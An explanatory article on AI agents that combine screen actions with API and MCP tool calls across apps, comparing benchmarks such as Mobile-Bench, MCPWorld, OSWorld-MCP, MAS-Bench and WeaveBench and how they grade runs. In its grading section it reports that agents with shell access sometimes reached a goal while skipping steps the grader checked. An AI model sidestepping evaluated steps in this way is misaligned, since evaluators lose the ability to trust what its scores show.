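# Agents that combine screen actions with API calls across several apps, and how checkpoints score their planning

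## What is a multi-app task, and in what ways can an agent act on it?

A multi-app task is a job on a phone or computer that needs two or more applications, usually because information from one has to go into another. For example, finding a flight, checking the route to the airport and sending both to a friend takes a travel app, a map app and a messaging app, and the departure time matters in all three. An AI agent can operate the screen by tapping and typing, as a person would, or it can send commands directly to the apps. Since 2024, researchers have built benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method) in which an agent may combine the two methods.

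### The agent loop

An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop. It receives a description of what is on the device, chooses an action, gets the result and chooses again, until it stops or runs out of steps. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* developer documentation calls this the "agent loop". The model writes each action as a request, such as a left click at the point (640, 60), and an ordinary program carries it out on the device and reports back.

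The loop also needs a memory. *Mobile-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a phone benchmark from Xiaomi and two Chinese universities, tested agents that keep an action history. After each step, the program records the action and whether it worked. The model then reads the new screen, writes a short note on what changed and what to do next, and judges whether the task is finished.

The model receives the contents of the screen in two main forms, screenshots and text. The text comes from a structured list of on-screen elements that phones and computers keep, often called an accessibility tree because screen readers for blind users rely on it. Deng and colleagues use the text form. They convert Android's list into HTML, the language of web pages, reasoning that models were trained on a great deal of it. The model then receives a message button as one line that gives its label, the app it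 belongs to and that it is clickable.

Text works well when the elements have labels, but some don't. Deng and colleagues give the example of the clock app, where the switch that turns on an alarm has no text description, so a model that reads only the text list will probably never press it. A screenshot shows the switch, but the model then has to recognise it by its appearance and work out where to press.

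### One alarm, two routes

A screen action is anything a person could do on the graphical interface, such as clicking, tapping, scrolling, dragging or typing. Mobile-Bench allows only click, scroll and input. An API (application programming interface) is the set of commands that a piece of software accepts from other software. An API call is a structured command that makes an app or the operating system do something without a screen action.

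Deng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a request to set an alarm for seven thirty. On the screen, an agent takes four steps, much as a person would: open the clock, start a new alarm, pick the time, and save. With an API call, it takes one.

The agent can set the alarm in one step by sending a command. Android Developers' *AlarmClock*, Google's reference page for the command, lists a "set alarm" action with optional parameters such as the hour (0 to 23), the minutes (0 to 59), the days of the week and a label. The agent sends the action with hour 7 and minutes 30, but it first has to decide whether the user meant morning, since 7:30 in the evening would be hour 19. If it leaves out the time, the clock app should open a screen for choosing one, and the agent then has to tap to select it.

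Another parameter, off by default, specifies that the clock app should skip any intermediate screen, such as a confirmation dialog. When it is on, the alarm may be set without appearing on the display, so an agent has to take another step to confirm it, such as sending a command that opens the list of alarms.

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives a desktop example of the same contrast. Installing an extension in the code editor VS Code takes at least four steps on the screen but only one call. Both teams chose their examples to show API calls at their best, so the examples illustrate the idea but don't indicate the average saving.

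### Intents, deep links, command lines and MCP

API calls reach an app by several mechanisms, and four of them come up constantly in this field.

The alarm command is an *intent*, a message that one Android app uses to request an action from another. According to Android Developers, an explicit intent names the exact component that should respond, while an implicit one names only the action, such as showing a place on a map. For an implicit intent, Android looks for an app that has declared it can perform the action. If several apps qualify, Android may show a dialog so the user can pick one.

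A *deep link* opens a particular place inside an app instead of its front page. Android turns the link into an intent and routes it to a suitable app, according to Android Developers' *Create deep links*. One Mobile-Bench task includes a deep link that opens the Chinese map app Amap at a route to Shanghai.

A *command line* takes typed instructions for the operating system. On Android, the usual one is the Android Debug Bridge (adb), a developer tool that can start an app, send an intent or open a deep link with a single command. Mobile-Bench sends its API calls through adb.

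The *Model Context Protocol*, or MCP, is a common standard for offering tools to language models. A tool is an API call with a name, a description and a list of parameters. Under the Model Context Protocol (2024) specification, a program called a server lists its tools, the model picks one and fills in the parameters, and the server returns a result or an error. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and McCaffrey (2026) reports in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* that it has been under the Linux Foundation since December 2025.

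These mechanisms return different things to the agent. When an agent in Mobile-Bench opens a flight-search page by intent, the action history records only that the call ran successfully, and the agent still has to read the flights on the page. An MCP tool can return the content directly, as text or as an image. So, especially on phones, a call often opens the right screen and the agent has to do the rest of the work there.

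### What each route can and cannot do

The main advantage of screen actions is that an agent can, in principle, operate any app a person can, including apps whose makers never planned for automation. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), a comparison by a Microsoft team, adds that screen actions are easier to supervise because the user can watch each click as it happens and step in.

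The price is speed and fragility. Every menu and text field can mean another trip around the loop, with another wait for the model. Apps also change: a redesign, a pop-up window or a button that has moved can throw off an agent that expected the old layout. And as Zhang and colleagues note, errors compound over many steps. To put made-up numbers on it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, completes ten steps correctly only about 60% of the time. (Real agents do sometimes recover, so this overstates the problem.)

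API calls avoid most of this. A call specifies exactly what should happen, doesn't depend on where a button is, and can replace a long series of taps. Developers can also control access to each call separately, whereas an agent that can use the whole screen may press something destructive by accident. But an agent can only use calls that somebody has exposed, and Zhang and colleagues observe that makers of mobile apps often restrict outside access to keep control of their own ecosystems. Calls also tend to run in the background, so the user may see the outcome without seeing how the agent got there.

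Zhang and colleagues base their argument mostly on how the two kinds of agent are designed, not on a head-to-head test. In March 2025 they judged that screen-operating agents were often less ready for production than API-based ones, and that judgement has become outdated faster than the rest of their argument. By February 2026 Google was building both approaches into Android. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) describes AppFunctions, which lets developers write functions that an assistant can discover and call on the phone itself. For example, a user can ask Google's assistant Gemini for pictures of their cat and get them from Samsung's photo gallery without opening it.

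For apps with no such integration, Google was building a framework that operates the screen, so it evidently did not expect every developer to write functions for agents soon. The framework started as a beta on a few phone models, with selected food delivery, grocery and rideshare apps in the US and Korea. Users can follow the agent in a live view and take over at any point, and Gemini is meant to alert them before it makes a purchase.

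### Tasks that cross apps

A *hybrid agent* can choose a screen action or an API call at each step. In the example of the flight, the route and the friend, it might open the travel app with a call, then scroll through the flights on the screen. It could open the map by deep link with the airport filled in as the destination. For the message, Android has a standard "send" intent that passes text to another app, though the agent may still have to pick the app and the friend by tapping.

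None of these calls moves the departure time from the travel app to the map by itself. The agent has to find the time, keep it and later enter it correctly in the map. If it copies the wrong time, the friend gets bad advice even when every later step succeeds.

Users also rarely name the apps they want. In one Mobile-Bench task, the user wants to book a flight from Beijing to Shanghai next Friday and asks for recommendations without naming an app. The expected solution uses Amap and either Ctrip or Qunar, both travel apps. Another task is to search for the latest technology news and share it with friends. All tasks start from the phone's home screen, so the agent must work out which apps it needs, in what order, and when to move from one to the next.

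### Pass rates and checkpoints

To compare agents on such tasks, a benchmark needs the same starting point for every run and a rule for what counts as success. Mobile-Bench runs on a simulated phone and loads a saved copy of the phone's state before each task, so that no agent benefits from changes an earlier one made.

The most common score is the pass rate, or success rate, which is the share of tasks judged fully complete, usually within a limit on the number of steps. Benchmarks differ in how they judge completion. Mobile-Bench uses the language model GPT-4. *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a desktop benchmark, uses open-source apps and adds code that detects the relevant events inside them, so the result doesn't depend on what the screen looks like.

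A pass rate gives no partial credit, so an agent that finds the flight and the route but never sends the message gets the same zero as one that never opens an app. A checkpoint is a condition, set in advance, that marks a key step or partial result, such as opening the map app or entering the right destination. The checkpoint score is the share of a task's checkpoints that a run satisfied, sometimes weighted, so the first agent can score higher than the second.

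### From separate benchmarks to hybrid ones

Before 2024, most research dealt with either screen actions or API calls, not both. World of Bits had agents operate web pages in 2017, and AndroidEnv brought a similar idea to Android in 2021. WebShop followed in 2022 and Mobile-Env in 2023. None of these four combined screen actions with API calls. ToolLLM, in 2023, aimed to teach language models to use more than 16,000 real-world APIs. Voice assistants on phones also relied on API calls, answering requests by calling functions behind the apps without touching the interface.

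In 2024, Deng and colleagues introduced Mobile-Bench, which combines screen actions with API calls on phones and adds multi-app tasks and checkpoints. They describe it as the first platform, to their knowledge, to offer both kinds of action to phone agents built on language models. Yan and colleagues list fifteen earlier benchmarks for phones, desktops and the web. In all but one, the agent could act only through the screen. The exception is AgentStudio, a desktop benchmark. Mobile-Bench isn't on the list, which suggests that phone and desktop researchers were not following each other's work closely.

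MCP made hybrid benchmarks easier to build by giving tools a common format. MCPWorld appeared in June 2025 with 201 tasks in ten desktop apps. OSWorld-MCP followed in October and added 158 tools to OSWorld, a widely used desktop benchmark whose standard setup had allowed only screen actions. Both were presented as the first of their kind. New hybrid benchmarks for phones appeared the same year. *MAS-Bench* (2025) combines screen actions with API calls, deep links and scripts, and *MobileWorld* (2025) adds MCP tools and tasks where the agent has to interact with the user.

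*Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026) compares agents that supplement the screen with general-purpose command lines against agents that have tools specific to each app. As the title indicates, agents can make these tools themselves, so the app's developer no longer has to supply them. *MAS-Bench* had already tested a version of this idea, in which an agent finds repeated sequences in its own action history and turns them into shortcuts for later tasks.

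## How do benchmarks let an agent use both the screen and API calls?

Offering API calls alongside the screen makes a benchmark harder to build. Its designers have to find or write the calls, test them, decide when to show them to the model, and work out how to grade a run that may never use the screen. Designers have given several reasons for including API calls anyway.

One reason to include API calls is efficiency. Deng and colleagues argue that a single call may replace dozens of screen steps, so a benchmark limited to the screen tests agents on a slow way of working. Voice assistants already use calls, but Deng and colleagues think these assistants lack a way to choose and order the apps when a request is vague or complicated. A language model could do that, and use the screen for whatever the calls can't do.

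Jia and colleagues were more concerned with fairness. By 2025, some agents came with their own tools, while others could only click and type. An agent with tools might score higher because it had a better model or just because it had better tools, so they offered every model the same tools on the same tasks.

Even when agents have the same tools, the program wrapped around the model affects the score. In the desktop benchmark *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put the same screen-control add-on into four agent programs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of the tasks when it ran in Anthropic's own program, Claude Code, but only 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Jia and colleagues ran their single models in one common setup, and they acknowledge that some might have scored differently in OSWorld's original setup.

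*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent Microsoft Research project, goes further, arguing that working through screenshots, mouse and keyboard makes a model follow human habits when it has better options. For example, an agent may struggle to locate a text field by its coordinates when the app already exposes the field's name and value in its accessibility tree. It may also move data manually when a few lines of code could process it.

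None of these designers drops the screen, since many apps, as *MobileWorld* points out, have no well-designed MCP interface.

### Where Mobile-Bench's calls came from

Mobile-Bench covers 29 apps. Deng and colleagues started with the apps that people had named in real requests to voice assistants, then added the most popular free apps in each app-store category. To find API calls, they analysed each app's package (the file that Android installs) for entry points open to other software. Code recovered this way comes with little explanation, so they tested each candidate through adb, the Android command-line tool. They ended up with 103 usable calls, most of which open or close a page, run a search, show details or flip a switch on the device. Because adb is a debugging tool, it also reaches system functions such as checking the battery.

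The API calls are spread unevenly. The eight basic utility apps, many of which come with the phone, have 38 calls in total. The three travel apps have five, and the only social app has three. Deng and colleagues explain that standard interfaces are easier to get for built-in tools. So an agent can often find a call for a phone setting, but will probably need the screen for a task that ends with a message to a friend.

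The calls also shaped the tasks, since GPT-4 wrote the multi-app tasks under instructions to stay within a list of available calls. All of the multi-app tasks involve calls, as do 85% of the single-app ones. On an ordinary phone, where nobody has matched the user's requests to calls in advance, an agent would probably have fewer chances to use calls.

Appium, a testing tool, reads the list of elements on the phone's screen as XML, a structured text format, which is then converted to HTML. The full list would be too long for the model's input, so the HTML keeps only what the agent needs, including the edges of any scrollable area.

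The agent has four actions: click, scroll, input and API call. Each task starts from the home screen, with the user's accounts already logged in. Because the apps are real, Deng and colleagues left out tasks that involve payments.

### A loop that tries a call first

Deng and colleagues also built the agent they tested. One of their examples is a request to play recent items from the listening history in Himalaya, an audio app.

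To plan, the model first receives the task and a list of apps with short descriptions, then writes which apps to use and what to do in each. Here, the plan is to open Himalaya and look for the playback history. Deng and colleagues sorted the API calls by app, so the plan also limits which calls the model receives.

Next, the program sends the model the current screen, the plan, the action history and the relevant calls. The model must output "yes" and a complete command if one of those calls suits the next step, or "sorry" if none does. In the example, it outputs a command that opens Himalaya's main page.

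If the model outputs "sorry", a second prompt asks for a screen action. This prompt includes advice to prefer clicking and typing to scrolling, try new buttons instead of repeating old ones, and go back to the home screen before switching apps. In the example, the agent first tries to skip an advertisement, but this fails because the element isn't valid. It then taps through to the user's own page and presses the history button.

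After every action, the model writes its note on what changed, then answers another prompt about whether the task is complete. With the history open, the model writes that it still has to press play and answers that the task isn't finished. The loop ends when the model answers yes or the agent reaches the step limit, which is 50 for multi-app tasks.

This agent always considers an API call first. The model sees the screen's contents and can decline to make a call, but it never compares a particular call with a particular tap. If it picks a poor call, the program runs that call and doesn't request a screen action in that round. The loop therefore provides little evidence of how a model would choose if it had both options at once.

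The published algorithm has the model consider API calls before screen actions, so a screen step takes more queries to the model. A step with an API call takes three queries: one to choose the call, one to write the note and one to check for completion. A screen step takes four, because the model must first reject the available calls. Mobile-Bench counts each as one step, so its step counts don't show this difference.

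The prompt for choosing a call also forbids the adb command that taps a point on the screen. Without that rule, the agent could perform screen actions through API calls, and the action history would no longer separate the two kinds of action. Desktop benchmarks have the same problem with their command lines.

### MCPWorld: the screen, the tools or both

To compare the routes directly, Yan and colleagues ran one agent on the same tasks with different sets of tools. The agent was Anthropic's computer-use demo, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the "GUI-only" (graphical user interface) setting, it had screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. In the "MCP-only" setting, it had the tools from each app's MCP server. In the hybrid setting, it had all of these, and no rule steered it towards either route. To the model, an MCP tool looks the same as the tool for clicking.

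The ten apps include VS Code, the 3D modelling program Blender and the reference manager Zotero. Yan and colleagues chose open-source apps that already had an MCP server. Many of these servers are community projects that cover different amounts of each app, so an agent restricted to MCP may lack the tool it needs. MCPWorld tests the choice between the screen and MCP within single apps, and leaves workflows across several apps to future work.

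The setting names are misleading because "GUI-only" also allowed shell commands (typed on the command line) and a file editor. For example, one task asks the agent to set the font size in a VS Code configuration file, which it can do with those tools without opening a menu. The main "MCP-only" results also come from runs with the shell available, since they match the shell-enabled figures in the paper's appendix. The main comparison is therefore between the shell plus the screen, the shell plus MCP tools, and all three together. When Yan and colleagues repeated the tests without the shell and the editor, which is closer to what the names suggest, success rates generally fell.

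Agents can also operate the screen through the shell. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a dedicated screenshot tool, but it took screenshots through shell commands 2.2 times as often as it used the tool. It also used the shell to move the mouse and press keys. A log that sorts actions by tool name would count all of these shell actions as command-line work.

### How OSWorld-MCP's tools were made and filtered

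OSWorld had tasks but no MCP tools, so Jia and colleagues assembled a set. They asked OpenAI's model o3 to write code that would complete each OSWorld task, ran the code and kept the 72 solutions that worked. The model then packaged each solution as a tool. Jia and colleagues added 192 tools from existing MCP servers, for a total of 264.

At least two reviewers with experience building screen agents then had to check and approve each tool. They removed duplicates and tools that could solve only one specific task, leaving 158 tools.

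Tools made from solutions to the benchmark's own tasks may suit the benchmark better than they suit real work. The review was supposed to prevent this, and Jia and colleagues also kept 25 tools from outside servers as distractors. Some of the tools that passed the review are still oddly specific. One scales the first sheet of a spreadsheet to a given number of pages and exports it as a PDF. Another changes whether VS Code's editor comes into focus when a program pauses during debugging.

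Jia and colleagues judge that at least one tool would make the work substantially more efficient in 250 of 361 tasks. An agent on an ordinary office computer would probably find a useful tool less often. The team couldn't build servers for the image editor GIMP or the mail program Thunderbird because of software version problems, so an agent will usually need the screen for the email part of a task.

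At each step, the model can either call a tool or use one of eleven basic actions, such as clicking, dragging, typing or ending the task. A retrieval program selects the tools that fit the app in use, because descriptions of all 158 would take up too much of the model's input.

To test this filter, Jia and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without it. The model's accuracy fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, and they report that it became less likely to use tools. When they kept the filter but listed the tools in random order instead of alphabetically, accuracy rose to 22.7%. If the order of a list can move the score by about two points, small differences between models on this benchmark are weak evidence that one is better.

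The filter also affects planning across apps. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 309 of the benchmark's tasks with a similar filter, which offers up to 18 of 120 tools. They note that the tools on offer change when the agent switches apps. An agent working in a spreadsheet may therefore have to make its plan before it learns that the presentation program has a tool for inserting images.

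### One list of actions

Fan and colleagues put screen actions and tools in a single list, with one entry for all eleven screen actions and one for each selected tool. The model makes exactly one call per step, and it chooses between a screen action and a tool without a separate program deciding for it. A poor choice is therefore the model's own mistake, unlike in Mobile-Bench. If the model calls a tool, it receives the result as text, cut off at 1,500 characters and normally followed by a new screenshot. If the call fails, it receives an error message that it can use to try again.

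Phone benchmarks have also begun to let agents use both the screen and API calls. *MobileWorld* lists `mcp_call`, which calls a tool, in the same table of actions as tapping, scrolling and asking the user a question. The tools mostly reach outside services, such as the code-hosting site GitHub and Amap's map data. In one task, the agent has to summarise the introductory file of a GitHub project and send the summary through Mattermost, a workplace chat app. It fetches the file with a tool, then writes and sends the message on the screen.

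The shortcuts in *MAS-Bench* act on the phone apps themselves. In its example from the Amazon app, an API call opens the shopping cart and a deep link runs a product search. A script can combine API calls, deep links and taps to carry out a workflow as one action.

*HybridCUA* (2026) argues that with a shell, nobody has to write tools for each app. Wang and colleagues keep the agent's shell and code tools and add two more. One takes screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. The other acts on elements in the accessibility tree, so the agent can press a button without working out where it is on the screen.

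Combining routes creates a new source of error, because an action through one route can make information from another out of date. For example, an agent might take a screenshot, open a dialog box through the accessibility tree, and then click a point it chose from the screenshot. The dialog may now cover that point.

Before a click, Wang and colleagues' interface compares the current arrangement of windows with the one in the last screenshot. If they differ, it blocks the click and sends the model a new screenshot. For actions through the accessibility tree, it checks that the chosen element still exists, and it doesn't substitute another one with a similar name.

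They also wrote a guide for the model, covering what each route can do and how to recover from errors. With the guide, the share of accessibility and screen calls rejected for malformed arguments fell from 17.37% to 1.36%. Some failures that look like poor choices of route may therefore come from a lack of instructions for using the interface.

### Tasks that require both routes

A benchmark can let an agent use both the screen and API calls without containing tasks that need both. Li and colleagues criticize MCPWorld and OSWorld-MCP for this, saying that each task still has an equivalent solution that uses only one of the two. They also found that on OSWorld, a command-line agent that couldn't see the screen matched a vision agent's accuracy in about half the steps.

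WeaveBench includes only tasks that its designers judge to need both the screen and the command line or code. In one type of task, the agent plays a desktop game to find out where a character or object misbehaves, then corrects the source code. Each of the 114 tasks must also involve several apps or processes, with information passing between them. Li and colleagues started from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works through the command line, and added a screenshot tool and nine basic screen actions. OSWorld-MCP instead started from the screen and added tools.

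When limited to either the screen or API calls, none of the four models tested passed more than 3.5% of the tasks. This supports the paper's claim that the tasks need both, but less strongly than it seems. According to the paper, the screen-only runs failed because screenshots filled the model's input before the task was over. That is a limit of the agent's memory, and a different agent might get further.

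Tasks like these are good for testing whether an agent can combine screen actions with API calls, but less useful for testing whether it picks the better option, because the task largely determines that choice.

### Grading a run by either route

A fair grader should give two agents the same credit for reaching the same result, even if one clicks and the other calls a tool. Some older benchmarks can't do this because they compare the agent's actions with a recorded sequence of screen steps. Jia and colleagues point out that such a recording can't be used to evaluate the other paths that tools make possible. For example, an agent that installs a VS Code extension with one call would fail because it never makes the expected clicks.

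Mobile-Bench isn't neutral between screen actions and API calls either. Its checkpoints can include an exact adb command, so an agent that gets the same result by tapping can lose credit.

Checking the screen at the end can miss changes made by an API call, because they may not be displayed. Output files are often better evidence, but Yan and colleagues list several weaknesses. An app may encrypt its files, save them late or never write the relevant information to disk. Graders also tend to check files after the agent has finished a step or the whole task, when a brief event may have left no trace.

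MCPWorld's main example is debugging in VS Code. In one task, the agent has to open a file, set breakpoints and start the debugger. A breakpoint pauses a running program at a chosen line so that a programmer can inspect it.

Screenshots are hard to time when grading a debugging task, because when the program pauses depends on its input and on which parts of the code run. A screenshot could be taken while the program is still running, or after the pause, when the agent may have moved on. Output files don't help much, since the most useful evidence is the values of the variables and the call stack (the list of functions in progress). Both are in memory during the pause, and VS Code doesn't normally save them.

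In MCPWorld, Yan and colleagues collect grading information from inside VS Code with a hook, a small piece of code that runs when a particular event occurs. When the program reaches a breakpoint, the hook records the call stack and the variables, and the grader checks whether the program stopped in the right place. This check works the same way whether the agent set the breakpoint with the mouse or with an MCP tool.

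The method depends on the app. For compiled programs, Yan and colleagues use Frida, a tool that can intercept a function in a running app without changing its source code. For apps written in languages such as Python or JavaScript, they insert small probes. Where an app already reports its state through an API, a log or a database, they read it from there.

This takes a lot of work because, for every task, annotators have to find the function that confirms success and decide which values count as correct. Language models helped them search the code. The approach also restricts MCPWorld to open-source apps.

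*MobileWorld* takes a similar approach on phones. It replaces commercial services with self-hosted open-source ones, such as Mattermost in place of Slack. The benchmark can then check a server's database, the phone's local storage or a signal from the app to see whether a message was sent.

Signals from inside an app don't depend on the screen, but they can depend on how the agent does the task. For example, an agent that edits a file through the shell may never trigger the function that a hook monitors. Yan and colleagues report that agents with shell access sometimes reached the final goal without taking key steps that the grader checked for.

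In WeaveBench, Li and colleagues treat the steps an agent takes as part of the task, so their judge model examines the action history as well as the finished files. If a task requires a screenshot of a working dashboard, for example, the image alone may not show whether the agent opened the dashboard or drew a picture of one.

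## How much do API calls help, and on which tasks?

An API call can help an agent by giving it fewer chances to make a mistake. In the earlier illustration, which uses made-up numbers, an agent gets each screen step right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. It completes a twelve-step task with probability 0.95^12, or about 54%.

Suppose one API call replaces four of those steps. All four steps would have worked with probability 0.95^4, or about 81%, so the call helps only if it works more often than that. Success on the whole task rises to 63% if the call works 95% of the time, like a single screen step, but falls to 46% if it works only 70% of the time.

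The more steps a call replaces, the less reliable it needs to be to help. A call that replaces ten steps helps if it works more than 60% of the time. Calls help less when the agent is better at screen actions. If each screen step works 99% of the time, the agent already completes the twelve-step task 89% of the time, and replacing four steps with a perfect call adds less than four percentage points.

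The illustration leaves out limits on run length as well as recovery. Benchmarks stop a run after a fixed number of steps or minutes, so an API call can help just by saving time.

An experiment in *MAS-Bench*, the phone benchmark with API calls, deep links and scripts, shows how much the reliability of shortcuts matters. The agent T3A, which reads a text list of the elements on the screen, attempted a random half of the tasks with different sets of shortcuts. It passed 43% with no shortcuts and 52% with shortcuts that the benchmark's designers had prepared, which worked every time. Another set replayed recordings of whole tasks, but the replays worked only 10% of the time because they couldn't handle changes in the phone's state, and the pass rate fell to 34%.

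Agents had generated three other sets of shortcuts, which worked 71% to 75% of the time. The pass rates with these sets were 38%, 43% and 49%, so shortcuts of similar reliability lowered the score in one case and raised it in another, although with only about 70 tasks, a six-point difference is about four tasks. The effect on speed was clearer. T3A took 189 seconds per task without shortcuts, 152 with the prepared ones, and 216 to 245 with the recorded or agent-generated ones.

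### Longer tasks gain more

Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on Mobile-Bench's three groups of tasks, with and without API calls:

| Task group | Step limit | Pass rate, with / without calls | Average steps, with / without | Checkpoint score, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One app, one task | 10 | 80.96% / 74.39% | 3.79 / 6.13 | 83.76 / 72.73 |
| One app, several tasks | 20 | 63% / 48% | 13.94 / 16.86 | 77.35 / 56.74 |
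| Several apps | 50 | 26.5% / 9.5% | 44.86 / 49.17 | 52.98 / 31.69 |

Removing the API calls hurt performance on every group of tasks, most of all on multi-app tasks, where GPT-4's passes fell from 53 of 200 to 19.

The gap between results with and without API calls would probably be smaller for a current agent. Deng and colleagues attribute the poor results without calls to inaccurate scrolling, inefficient exploration and failure to press graphical buttons. Their agent read the screen only as text, and an agent that sees screenshots has less need for API calls to get around unlabelled buttons. The multi-app tasks were also written to suit the available calls.

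The agent's step and history limits also matter. Without API calls, the multi-app runs averaged 49 of the 50 allowed steps, so most probably ran out. The agent also kept only the last 20 entries of its action history on these tasks. If individual taps fill those entries, the agent may lose track of what it did in an earlier app.

The fall in the checkpoint score is harder to interpret, because about 29% of Mobile-Bench's checkpoints are themselves API calls, which an agent without calls can't satisfy. Deng and colleagues don't say that they rescored the runs to allow for this. If GPT-4 with calls had satisfied API checkpoints as often as the other kinds, losing them would by itself lower its score by about 25 points on the simplest tasks, 23 on the middle group and 16 on the multi-app tasks. The actual falls were 11, 21 and 21 points. This estimate is crude, because the 29% is an average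 over the whole dataset, but it suggests that the scoring could account for most of the fall. The pass rates are therefore better evidence that calls help.

MCPWorld's desktop tasks show a similar pattern with a smaller overall gain. Yan and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet three attempts of up to 300 seconds at each of 201 tasks in each setting. It passed 70.65% of the tasks with the screen, 53.23% with MCP tools and 75.12% with both. The screen setting included the command line, so the 4.47-point gain is what MCP tools add to an agent that can already do some work without the screen.

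The difference between 70.65% and 75.12% is nine tasks. Seven of them are among the 45 tasks that take a person more than ten screen steps, where the pass rate rose from 35.56% to 51.11%. On tasks of up to five steps, the pass rate stayed at 90.41%.

For tasks of five to ten steps, the paper's text contradicts its table. Yan and colleagues write that adding MCP lowered the success rate, and they suggest that long tool descriptions led the model into mistakes, but their table shows a small rise, from 72.29% to 74.70%.

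Much of the overall gain may be due to speed. Running out of time caused about eleven failures in the screen setting (18.64% of the total there), but only about one with both routes. The number of failures that Yan and colleagues attribute to limited reasoning stayed a little above 40. This suggests that the tools mostly helped the agent finish within five minutes, and that a longer time limit would have narrowed the gap. MCPWorld's version of a checkpoint score, the share of key steps completed, rose only from 68.82% to 69.63%.

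The MCP setting did worst overall, largely because its tools didn't cover enough of each app. Missing functions caused 48.42% of its failures. It still passed 40% of the longest tasks, slightly more than the screen setting did.

### Agents that struggle with the screen often gain most

Jia and colleagues tested six models on OSWorld-MCP with and without the benchmark's tools. Each figure below is the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

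| Model | 15 steps, screen only | 15 steps, with tools | 50 steps, screen only | 50 steps, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4 | 20.5 | 13.3 | 27.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.3 | 20.4 | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.4 | 31.3 | 33.8 | 39.1 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 27.9 | 32.0 | 34.0 | 38.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 35.3 | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did worst with the screen alone and gained the most from tools, 12 to 14 points. Claude 4 Sonnet, which did best with the screen alone, gained only three to five points. This roughly fits the illustration, since a call helps more when it replaces steps that often fail. But a model also has to be able to use the tools. Qwen2.5-VL was nearly as weak on the screen as o3, yet it gained less than a point when allowed 50 steps.

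When o3 had only the screen, raising its limit from 15 steps to 50 added 4.5 points, while giving it tools under the 15-step limit added 12.1. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the extra steps added 9.9 points and the tools added 5.1. It seems that Claude could often finish on the screen if it had enough steps, while o3 was failing for other reasons.

The gains appeared mainly on tasks where reviewers had judged that a tool would make the work more efficient. Under the 15-step limit, o3's accuracy rose from 8.5% to 25.4% on these 250 tasks, but only from 7.8% to 9.1% on the other 111.

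Claude 4 Sonnet's gain of 3.2 points under the 50-step limit is less certain, because reordering the tool list alone changed Gemini's score by about two points. The reduction in steps is clearer, with Claude's average falling from 24.7 to 20.1 and o3's from 44.8 to 32.1.

Tasks that require several tools remained difficult. Of the tasks that involve four rounds of tool calls, Claude 4 Sonnet completed none with the screen alone and 16.7% with tools.

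### Phone shortcuts save steps and time

The main experiments in *MAS-Bench* test more recent phone agents than Mobile-Bench did. The benchmark has 139 tasks in 11 Android apps, and 47 use more than one app. An agent can complete every task using only screen actions. Every task also has at least one useful shortcut, but no shortcut completes a whole task. The full set of shortcuts has 70 deep links, 11 API calls and seven scripts.

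Shortcuts helped MobileAgentV2 the most, raising its pass rate from 35.2% to 63.3%. This agent works from screenshots and ran here on Gemini 2.5 Pro. GLM-4.5V, a general-purpose model that was already fairly good at using the phone's screen, still rose from 52.6% to 68.3%, the highest score in the comparison.

The gains varied widely, even within one family of models. The pass rate of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL rose from 25.9% to 42.5%, but that of the 4-billion-parameter version rose only from 22.8% to 23.7%, and it needed more steps. ScaleCUA-32B, a model specialised for screen work, made almost no shortcut calls, and its pass rate fell from 23.1% to 21.6%. This drop gives some idea of how much scores can change for reasons other than using shortcuts, such as chance or a longer prompt.

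Shortcuts can also let a weak agent complete some multi-app tasks. When MobileAgentV2 ran on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, it passed none of the 47 multi-app tasks with the screen alone and 11 (23.4%) with shortcuts.

When MobileAgentV2 ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, shortcuts cut its average number of steps from 19.3 to 12.9 and its time per task from about 23 minutes to 16. The number of tokens the model processed fell by only 16%, perhaps because it also had to read descriptions of the shortcuts.

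*MAS-Bench* also compares the agent with a person using only the screen. On the tasks it completed, MobileAgentV2 without shortcuts took 12% more steps than the person, but with shortcuts it took 31% fewer. Step counts somewhat overstate the benefit of shortcuts because a script that makes several taps counts as one action, so the time saved is a fairer measure.

### Tasks chosen to need both routes

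Li and colleagues object that one route, either screen actions or API calls, is usually enough in the earlier desktop benchmarks. They note that adding the second route raised the best single-route score by only 4.5 points on MCPWorld and 3.2 on OSWorld-MCP. The OSWorld-MCP figure is for Claude 4 Sonnet, the highest-scoring model. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 13.9 points under the same step limit, so a second route can help considerably even when the tasks don't strictly require it.

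Their own benchmark, WeaveBench, has three rules for admitting a task:

- The agent must have to coordinate what it sees or does on the screen with changes it makes through the command line or code, all in the same run.
- An expert's solution must contain several alternating phases of screen work and command-line or code work.
- The task must span several independent apps or processes whose states are linked, so that the agent has to carry information between them.

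Li and colleagues support the first rule with a list of 19 operations that they consider possible only through the command line or only through the screen. The command-line operations include tracing a program's requests to the operating system and reading a database's plan for running a query. The screen operations include playing a game in real time and checking what an app has drawn. Every task needs at least one operation of each kind.

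In 11 of the 114 tasks, however, the only such operations are writing a structured data file and observing an app on the screen. The benchmark requires both because its standard outputs are a data file and screenshots as evidence. These tasks need the two routes because of how the agent has to document its work, and the same job might need only one if the user just wanted the result.

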